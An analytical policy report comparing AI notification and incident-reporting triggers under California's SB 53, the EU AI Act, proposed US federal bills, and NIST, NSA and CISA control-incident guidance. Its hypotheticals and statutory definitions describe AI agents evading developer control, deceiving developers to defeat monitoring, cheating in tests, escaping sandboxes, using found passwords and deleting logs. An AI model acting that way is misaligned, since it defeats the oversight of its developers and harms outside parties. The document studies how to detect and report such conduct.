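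The developer's framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. Kwon and Casper suggest either asking what the model does, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, or setting a limit on the total computing it uses while running. Regulators could check a computing limit more easily, but it might not track risk, because a single task on a sensitive server can pose more risk than a year of proofreading.

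European law is less clear, because it ties most duties to "placing on the market". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, and the objections to them. One argument starts from the Act's coverage of AI systems that a company puts into service, which can include supply "for own use". That provision applies to systems, whereas the notification duty applies to models. The argument connects the two through Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a company's own model should count as placed on the market when the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Internal use nearly always involves such a system, because employees need an interface and the model needs tools.

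The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model likewise counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU.

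The case against coverage rests on the main text of the Act. Its scope clause covers general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market, which means supplied for distribution or use on the EU market. A company whose staff in San Francisco are a model's only users can argue that it hasn't supplied the model to anyone in Europe. A recital can help interpret a law but can't create an obligation by itself. The Commission's guidance isn't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

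A developer might also rely on the exemption for systems used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo's analysis, think it should not apply to the use of AI to speed up work on a commercial model. Their argument is persuasive because the exemption requires research to be the sole purpose. On balance, the case for coverage is strong when a model helps run a service that Europeans use, and much weaker when it only helps staff abroad design its successor.

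Even if the Act applies to internal models, it is unclear what their developers must send the Commission. Kwon and Casper say that the Commission would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, because the Code requires a Model Report only for models the company places on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system places it on the market, the company should have to submit a Model Report as well.

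### Reporting a dangerous capability

A capability trigger could avoid many of these questions because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. The main American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which the House referred to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A developer would then have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that "reportable activity" related to a designated model had occurred.

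The bill's list of reportable activity includes events, such as the theft of model weights, a model's attempt to evade human oversight, or a near miss in which only luck prevented harm. It also includes capabilities, so a developer would have to report that its model could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The developer would also have to report a model's ability to automate AI research, and Commerce could add to the list by regulation.

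Two details would narrow what developers must report to the government. The item on AI research applies only when the model shows the ability "when unprompted". Developers normally ask their models to do research, so an agent that does it very well on request might fall outside the item. Developers also need not report that a model evaded control in a test designed to provoke this, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what it would do in deployment. But companies run these tests because they don't know how the model will behave in deployment, so to use this exception they must already know what the tests are meant to find out.

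The designation step is also partly circular. In setting thresholds, Commerce must give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities on the reporting list. The government may therefore designate a model because of an ability it already knows about, and then receive a report of the same ability. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model Commerce has not designated has no duty to report it. Commerce could reduce this problem by using its power to set "other" thresholds, such as compute, to designate models before anyone knows what they can do.

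The bill gives developers unusually strong incentives to report. The penalty for a missed report could be up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offence, so a month's delay could cost about $60 million. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could not use it to regulate that developer. Governments could still use it to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The bill also lets developers submit an incomplete first report and add to it as they learn more.

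### Who measures and what a borderline result means

Developers usually measure their own models' capabilities. The House bill does not require them to test, so a company that never checks whether its model can help build a weapon may have no reason to believe that it can. Commerce could inspect the company's records but would find no test results. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do the measuring. As Kwon and Casper explain, the Department of Energy could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights for evaluation, but it would first have to know which companies to ask.

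The executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing before release. Results can arrive early enough for the developer to change the model's safeguards, whereas the seven-day period in the House bill might not start until customers already have the model. But a developer that expects an alarming result can decline the test. A notification duty would apply to that developer if it ran the same test privately and found the capability.

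A capability test can give an ambiguous result even when the tester is willing. California leaves capability thresholds to each large developer, and the House bill leaves them to Commerce, so the example here is a hypothetical rule that requires a report if a model breaks into a simulated company network in more than 20 per cent of attempts. With 50 attempts, a model whose true success rate is 15 per cent would exceed the threshold by chance about 12 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is 25 per cent would fail to exceed it about 26 per cent of the time. With 500 attempts, both error rates fall below 1 per cent, although a model with a true rate of 19 or 21 per cent would still be hard to classify.

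More test attempts don't help if the testers have not brought out the model's full ability. A model may fail with basic software and succeed with better tools or more time to reason. If engineers release a model in January and find a better set-up in March, its success rate could rise from 10 to 30 per cent without any change to the model, and the capability would become reportable two months after release. Even an exact success rate leaves some doubt about the danger, because a simulated network only approximates a real one.

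Regimes differ in who bears this doubt. In the EU, a model above the compute threshold counts as highly capable unless its developer shows otherwise, so a borderline result leaves the duties in place. Because the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, a score that doesn't earn an exemption one year could earn one later. The House bill relies on what the developer "reasonably believes" about harm that a capability "could" enable. Under that wording, one developer might report at a probability of 10 per cent and another might not report at 25 per cent, and both could have a reasonable argument.

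### Notice of every release or only of dangerous capabilities

Automatic notice of every release is easier to enforce. It is usually clear that a release has happened, except with pilots and internal use, and a small office could handle the number of notices that Kumar and Manning's forecast implies. But the notices for a harmless model and a dangerous one may look much the same. If the invoice company were too small to count as a large developer, its report in California would list the agent's languages and intended uses without assessing risk.

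A report of a dangerous capability gives officials a better reason to act, but it doesn't show how the model affects others. A model that can break into networks may harm nobody if its safeguards hold, while the invoice agent can corrupt suppliers' records without having any capability on the House bill's list. When a developer files no report under a capability trigger, it is also hard for officials to tell whether it tested the model and found nothing or never ran the test.

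A list of releases would help officials tell these cases apart. Kwon and Casper observe that a power to demand documents is of little use to regulators who don't know which systems exist. If Commerce had a list of twelve designated models released in a year, but capability reports on only seven, it could ask for the test results on the other five.

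## Triggers based on effects a deployment might have

A trigger can also depend directly on the harm a deployment might do to outsiders, which the developer has to forecast. The law has to specify what type of harm counts, how large and how likely it must be, and how much the model must contribute to it. Legislators have often given figures for size but described likelihood and contribution with adjectives such as "foreseeable" and "material", which are harder to apply.

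### Three definitions of a serious risk

SB 53, in the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

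- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Federal proposals have borrowed from this definition. The FRONTIER Act has the same casualty and dollar figures, and a June 2026 discussion draft largely follows the states' wording, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

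In California, a forecast of catastrophe usually goes into a large developer's transparency report or periodic summaries and doesn't start a reporting deadline. The only exception is that if a model deceives its developer outside a test, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", the developer must report this within 15 days, even if the model has harmed nobody.

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model and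 use it. The definition contains no casualty or dollar figure.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a reporting deadline triggered by a forecast. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had pitched the draft to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would periodically assess each covered developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

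Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would allow a model to be blocked only if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as an early, private draft.

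| | SB 53: catastrophic risk | EU AI Act: systemic risk | Anthropic's draft: imminent enumerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Death, serious injury or property damage, by a listed route | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Death, serious injury or damage, by a shorter list of routes |
| Size | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | "Significant impact" on the EU market | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
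| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Actual or reasonably foreseeable | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Model's contribution | Material | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | The model "poses" the risk |
| Source | AGORA | EU AI Act | CNA |

### Economic and political harm

SB 53 counts intangible as well as tangible property, so if an agent acting alone stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency, the loss would be large enough and of the right type. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law excludes lost equity value, so a fall in share prices would not count, however large. It is also doubtful whether lost wages are "property". A model that swung an election with forged recordings would fall outside the definition unless it also caused deaths, injuries or property damage on the required scale.

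European law covers a much wider range of effects. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* lists negative effects on democratic processes and economic security among the possible systemic risks, along with the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that would have the Department of Energy test models, also defines "adverse AI incidents" broadly, including serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

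A wide list includes effects that are normal for a useful product. If the invoice agent works well, it may put bookkeeping firms out of business. Their losses are external effects, but few people would want a company to notify the government whenever its product might beat a competitor's. A law that covers economic harm therefore has to separate wrongful losses from the ordinary results of competition. A list limited to deaths, injuries and property damage largely avoids this problem, but it leaves out political manipulation.

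### Whether small harms add up

SB 53 doesn't define a "single incident". Suppose a faulty update makes the invoice agent overwrite bank details at 8,000 suppliers in one night, costing them an average of $150,000, or $1.2 billion in total. The damage exceeds the threshold if the whole update counts as one incident, but if each supplier's loss is a separate incident, every one is far below it. If the agent caused the same total through unrelated mistakes over a year, the losses would almost certainly not count as one incident.

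The law doesn't combine different kinds of harm either, so an incident that seriously injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both limits. These limits are also likely to stay the same for some time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the limits.

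The single-incident rule makes sense because almost any popular product does a great deal of damage if its small losses are added together. If ten million users each lose $100 a year to a program's mistakes, the total is $1 billion a year, but an emergency office could do little with a report of it. A law that added up small harms would also need to set a period for counting them, and perhaps subtract the errors people made before they had the software.

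The EU definition does not require harm to come from a single incident. It refers to risks that spread at scale, and a small error repeated by thousands of companies fits that description. It is still unclear how large the combined harm must be to have a significant impact on the EU market.

### How likely the harm must be

A harm is "foreseeable" if someone could anticipate it, even if it is unlikely. A harm with a 1-in-10,000 chance is foreseeable once the company's own risk team has written it down. "Reasonably" suggests that the test is what a careful developer would anticipate, so a company can't avoid it by failing to consider the harm. Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses a similar term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

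"Material" excludes more, but it has at least two plausible meanings. It could mean that the probability itself must be more than negligible, in which case a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion loss might not count. Or it could mean that the risk must matter when probability and size are considered together. That risk and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected loss of $10 million, so it would be odd to report one and ignore the other. SB 53 doesn't specify which meaning applies or give a figure.

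New York's RAISE Act, as proposed in 2025, set a higher bar by requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This is a poor test for early warning. A company would presumably not release a model it thought would probably cause a catastrophe, so officials most need to hear about cases where catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

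"Imminent" adds a requirement about time. A hazard with a steady 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm each year has about a 1-in-12,000 chance of doing so in any given month, so it may not become imminent until the accident is under way. The word fits a known plot to release a pathogen next week much better than a permanent weakness in a widely used AI agent.

In Anthropic's draft, a strict test makes sense for the power to halt a model, because a court order could shut down a product that many people rely on. A report to the Commerce Department is far less disruptive and could reasonably have a lower threshold. If the same test governs both, officials would hear from the evaluators only when the case for a halt was already strong. The deadline could also allow long delays, since evaluators who found the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment could wait another seven weeks and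 three days to report it.

The answer also depends on whether one measures each developer's risk or the combined risk. Suppose 50 developers each run a deployment with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 per cent. Each developer could argue that its own risk was immaterial, but a government responsible for the whole country would consider the combined risk material. None of the three definitions requires a developer to consider other companies' deployments.

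### How much the model must contribute

Harm from AI usually has several causes. Suppose a criminal group has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a hospital network without a model's help and a 3 per cent chance with it. The model adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, but that is a 50 per cent increase. People could disagree about whether the model "materially" contributes to the harm, depending on which figure they use.

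SB 53 excludes two kinds of risk. A developer need not count risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can do many tasks). A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that rival models give it too. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially. This could matter for agents, which normally work through other companies' programs.

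The European test is hard to apply to ordinary mistakes for a different reason. It covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, yet an older, weaker model could also corrupt invoices, and would probably do so more often. The developer of the invoice agent could therefore argue that its errors are not a systemic risk. But *Recital 110* says that a model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools all influence systemic risk. An agent that changes thousands of records without supervision may depend on advanced capabilities even if each mistake is simple.

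### A rare disaster and a certain small loss

To see how the wordings differ, suppose the invoice agent is widely used and its developer is large enough for each law to apply. Each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the agent evades its developer's control and corrupts payment systems, causing $5 billion in property damage. The agent is also nearly certain to cause 8,000 suppliers to lose $2,500 each, a total of $20 million.

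The expected loss from the disaster is 0.001 × $5 billion, or $5 million a year. The expected loss from the small errors is about $20 million. On average, the small errors cost outsiders four times as much, although only the disaster would require an emergency response.

The last two rows of the table are hypothetical rules, included for comparison.

| Wording | 0.1 per cent chance of $5 billion | Near-certain $20 million |
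|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | Only if 0.1 per cent a year is "material" | No, far too small and not a single incident |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Probably, if advanced capabilities cause it | Doubtful, because the impact may not be "significant" |
| Anthropic's draft: imminent enumerated risk | Probably not, because nothing suggests that it is near | No, far too small |
| SB 53's size limits with a "probable consequence" test | No, far too unlikely | No, far too small |
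| Any source of harm with an expected yearly loss above $10 million | No, the expected loss is $5 million | Yes |

The expected-loss rule covers the routine errors and misses the disaster, which is the reverse of what most legislators seem to want. Lowering its limit to $4 million would cover both, but also many ordinary products. The rule counts a dollar lost by a supplier that can absorb it the same as a dollar lost in a collapse that the payment system can't absorb. A legislature that cares about both kinds of harm probably needs a separate test for each.

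Whether SB 53 covers a disaster also depends on its cause. If the $5 billion loss came from a simple programming error while the agent was following instructions, it would not have happened in any of the ways the statute lists. The developer would then have no catastrophic risk to describe under the statute, even if it were certain that the loss would occur.

### Whether anyone can check the forecast

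The main argument for triggers based on a deployment's possible effects is that the public cares about those effects, and compute thresholds and capability tests measure them only indirectly. A forecast of effects can account for who uses the model, which systems it can reach and what happens when it fails.

In practice, most laws give up part of this advantage. SB 53 applies its definition only to models above a compute threshold, and Anthropic's published policy framework, on which its draft bill is based, covers only developers that train very large models. In the EU, however, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations. *Recital 110* gives it a reason to look beyond compute, since systemic risk also grows with a model's reach. Officials can designate a model without waiting for the developer to admit that it is dangerous. But a developer below the threshold doesn't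 have to announce its model, so the Commission must learn about it in some other way.

Forecasts can be useful even when the probability is little more than a guess. According to Georgetown University's CSET, the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk and reduce the risks until they judge them acceptable. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers describe this analysis in the Model Report, which the EU's AI Office receives before the model goes on the market. Officials can then see which accidents the company considered and ask about those it left out. For the invoice agent, they might notice that the company had studied theft in detail but never considered what would happen if two customers' agents edited the same record.

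The strongest objection to these triggers is that nobody can check the probabilities. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold and that companies should disclose when one does. The survey also found that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Participants were not directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, and the survey may have implied that they were.

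Errors in such forecasts can take a long time to detect. Suppose 20 developers each report a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster. If they are right and their risks are independent, the chance of no disaster in ten years is 82 per cent. If the true risk is five times higher, that chance is still 37 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the developers had been honest or competent. According to Baker Botts, no incident disclosed by leading AI companies as of early November 2026 had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so there were no past cases of that size to compare a forecast with.

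One option is to require more scrutiny when a risk is poorly understood. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes scaling requirements such as transparency and human oversight to both the severity of a risk and the uncertainty about it. If a notification duty followed the same principle, a developer whose estimate of a risk ranged from 0.001 to 3 per cent might have to report even if its best guess was low. However, this would give companies a reason to claim a narrower range than their evidence supported, because doing so could exempt them from reporting.

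SB 53 can punish dishonesty more easily than error. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could be penalized for reporting an estimate of 0.1 per cent when its own engineers had calculated 5 per cent, but might not be if it had sincerely used a poor method. The law also protects certain safety employees who disclose that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and these employees may be the only people outside management who know that two estimates exist.

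Legislators can rely less on forecasts by asking companies about things they can already observe. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Politico's account that the rewritten FRONTIER Act would widen reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A company can tell from its own records how much of that work its models do, without estimating the chance that the work will end in a catastrophe.

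## Triggers based on incidents: harm done, near misses and loss of control

Incident triggers apply to events that have already happened, so developers don't have to forecast. They still have to establish what happened, who was harmed and whether their model was the cause, often within days. American and European lawmakers have chosen different triggering events and standards of proof. Federal guidance of October 2026 leaves harm out of its definition entirely.

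### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and harm results
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

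Under the first item, the theft of a model is not reportable by itself. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in January and uses them in June to attack a hospital, where a patient dies. The theft becomes reportable in June, and only if the developer learns that the attackers used its model. It may well not find out, because the thieves run their copy on their own computers and the developer has no logs of its use. The developer therefore has no duty to warn anyone between January and June, when a warning would be most useful.

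The injury doesn't have to be serious, so one broken finger is enough under the first and third items. Property damage doesn't count under either. If the invoice agent escaped its operator's control and destroyed $900 million worth of suppliers' records without hurting anyone, the loss would not be a critical safety incident. The same statute contains a second definition, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, which adds property damage to the item on model weights. That definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection but creates no duty to report.

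California's list was once broader. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that amendments made to address opponents' concerns had limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

The second item is ambiguous. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm exceeds the law's limits of 50 people or $1 billion. On a looser reading, it materializes when the dangerous event happens, even if the harm stays below those limits. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's expert advice, releases a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and kills three people. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, so whether the developer must report depends on which reading is right.

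The fourth item is the only one that doesn't require harm, but it applies only if the model deceives its developer. An agent that tricks a supplier's clerk into revealing a password doesn't qualify, and neither does one that breaks a rule openly. If the invoice agent opened payroll files against instructions but left a full record, there would be no deception. Deleting the record would be deceptive, but the company would still have to decide whether the deletion showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so a model that secretly cheats in an ordinary bookkeeping test could fall under the law.

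A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If an agent had taken over a factory's machines but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the deadline would not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. The 24 hours will therefore usually begin after the first injury.

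The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. None of these items is specifically about the people or companies affected.

### New York and Illinois start the clock earlier

New York and Illinois have adopted California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. New York's law was broader when the governor first signed it in December 2025. According to the National Law Review, it covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", as well as critical harm itself. An amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced this with California's list, and the governor signed it on 27 March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Late changes in both states therefore removed the requirement to report most incidents in which risk had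 increased but nobody had come to harm.

In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor described a deadline of 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred. A developer could postpone that deadline by taking longer to decide. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), also counts the deadline from when the developer learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

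The law joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which prevails. If a company could always wait for its own determination, the second starting point would add almost nothing, so a court would probably apply whichever came first.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by counting the 72 hours only from the facts that establish a reasonable belief. The report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

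A reasonable-belief test is objective, so a company that has the relevant facts can't escape the duty to report by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But the company must first have learned those facts. For most items on the list, the facts include an injury to an outsider and a link between that injury and the model, which are the facts a developer is least likely to find in its own logs.

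### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
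- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition also requires harm to have occurred, but it covers much more harm than the American state laws do. If the invoice agent published a supplier's payroll files, it might breach data-protection rules and so cause a serious incident in the EU, but this would not be an incident in California, New York or Illinois. The property test sets no dollar threshold, so a loss of $50 million could be reportable. However, a company whose agent cost 8,000 suppliers $2,500 each might reasonably be unsure whether this counted as one serious harm to property or 8,000 minor harms.

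The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to make a first report of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying out its own weights, are not a category in the Act's definition. Signatories have more time to report a death than a power failure, which makes sense if the purpose is emergency response, because a failing grid can endanger more people every hour.

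These periods start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. The signatory must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report can therefore be early and uncertain, because the authority won't have to rely on it alone.

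### Loss of control without injury

The FRONTIER Act, in its July 2026 text, would require a report within 72 hours for four kinds of incident that resemble California's. Its main change is that unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody came to harm. A model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls would also be reportable without harm, again with an exception for tests designed to elicit it. Only the fourth kind requires harm. The bill would require the developer in the earlier example to report the theft in January rather than after a death in June.

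The bill leaves the meaning of "loss of control" unclear. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, has escaped its developer's control on any natural reading. It is less clear whether the term covers an agent that ignores a stop command for ten seconds and then obeys, or one that pays an invoice a day before its instructions allow. The state laws require an injury, which excludes nearly all such cases. Without that requirement, the number of reports the government receives depends on what "control" means.

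### The federal definition of a control incident

Three federal agencies give a fuller definition in their October guidance: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures. These limits must serve to define the agent's task or to keep the agent under human oversight.

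The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to involve hacking or affect an outside party. NIST, NSA and CISA give as examples an agent that moves machinery without authorization, contacts outsiders, exploits a person's mistake in configuring a system, or makes unauthorized financial transactions. The last example could easily describe the invoice agent.

A company can often identify such an incident from its own records. If the agent opened a supplier's payroll files, engineers can compare its log with its permissions and see that it wasn't allowed to. They don't need to know whether anyone copied the data or how much harm the supplier suffered, which the supplier may be unable or unwilling to tell them.

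The definition also covers episodes that stay within the developer's own systems. The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that about half of the unauthorized actions by AI agents that came to light between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. The count is informal and its author sells security products, but if it is roughly right, a trigger that required an outside effect would miss about half of these actions.

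These voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them. That could include a firm that rents another company's model, which the state laws do not cover. According to the National Law Review's summary of the reporting practices, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target. They should first meet any legal reporting duties, then share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

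State law could eventually make some federal guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, according to the section of the law reproduced by CounselStack. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would then violate California law if it failed to comply with it. The October practices as written would probably not qualify, because they request voluntary information sharing rather than imposing a duty with a deadline. Illinois adds the condition that the federal document must require independent audits.

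| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | How sure must the developer be that its model was responsible? | Deadline and what starts it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, except for deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | It must have discovered an incident; no lower standard stated | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk to life | California Legislature |
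| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours from a determination or from facts that establish reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that establish reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, except for serious cybersecurity breaches | Suspicion with reasonable likelihood | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | EU AI Act; Code of Practice |
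| FRONTIER Act (July text, not law) | No, for three of four kinds | No link to outside harm needed for those three | 72 hours | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Federal guidance: control incident | No | The agent acted without instruction; no link to outside harm needed | No binding deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Federal guidance: near miss | No | The event created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | No binding deadline | NIST, NSA and CISA |

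### One accident and several deadlines

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the invoice agent, locked out of a supplier's payment system, gets into the supplier's warehouse controls and restarts a conveyor belt, which breaks a worker's arm. The supplier complains on 3 March, and the developer finds that its agent was connected to the conveyor at the time. By 12 March its engineers have ruled out other causes. On 15 March a committee formally determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

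In Illinois, the complaint and the log together probably establish a reasonable belief, so the report is due on 6 March. In New York, it is due on the same day if the earlier starting point applies, or on 18 March if the company may wait for its committee. In California, it is due on 18 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it saw the log, or on 27 March if discovery means ruling out the other causes. Under the EU's Code, a signatory became aware of its model's possible involvement on 3 March, so its first report is due on 18 March if a broken arm counts as serious harm to health.

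Reports of this one accident could therefore be due anywhere from three days to more than three weeks after the complaint. This range comes mostly from differences in what starts the deadline, which lawyers can dispute, and less from the number of days allowed. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized California's rule as 15 days "of the incident", though the statute counts from discovery.

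A control-based trigger would not have required the broken arm. If the company's monitoring had flagged the agent's entry into the warehouse system on 1 March, the company could have recognized a control incident that evening, two days before the supplier complained.

### What counts as "significant" and "implicit"

This simplicity makes other words, such as "significant", hard to apply. Suppose the invoice agent performs a million tasks a month and exceeds its permissions in one of every 5,000, or 200 times a month. Most of these episodes might consist of opening the wrong folder. One company might count an action as significant only if the agent changed a record, and find 10 control incidents. Another, applying the same definition to the same behaviour in equally good faith, might also count any access to personal data and find 60.

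NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as a subject for future work. They say that severity may depend on the degree of impact on internal or external systems, and that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Effects on outsiders are therefore irrelevant to whether a control incident has occurred, but they can influence how the company should respond. The company can postpone the difficult judgement about those effects, which may be useful, but it can't avoid it entirely.

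"Implicit policies" raise a different difficulty. Suppose the agent needs a missing invoice number, finds a clerk's password in an old email and uses it to log in. No written rule mentions passwords in old emails, but any manager would say that the agent should have known better. If it had instead telephoned the supplier's finance director at home on a Sunday, managers might disagree about whether it had broken a rule or merely been rude. In such cases, the company has to decide afterwards what its policy was, when it already knows the outcome.

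Deleting the word "implicit" would create a worse problem. A company could then avoid control incidents by writing no policies, while a careful competitor with 50 pages of rules recorded violations every day. The current definition reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it, because breaches of written rules are still easier to identify than breaches of unwritten ones. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents clear instructions about the scope and limits of their task. If more companies do this, fewer incidents will have to be judged against implicit policies.

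"Uninstructed" is not completely clear either. It means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. But people give agents goals and leave them to choose the steps. If a manager tells the agent to "get these invoices settled today, whatever it takes", the company could argue that the agent was following instructions when it used the clerk's password.

### Near misses

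Under the October guidance, a control near miss is an event that didn't result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If the clerk's password had expired, the login would have failed, but the company would still have learned that its agent would use other people's passwords. None of the state laws requires a report of this.

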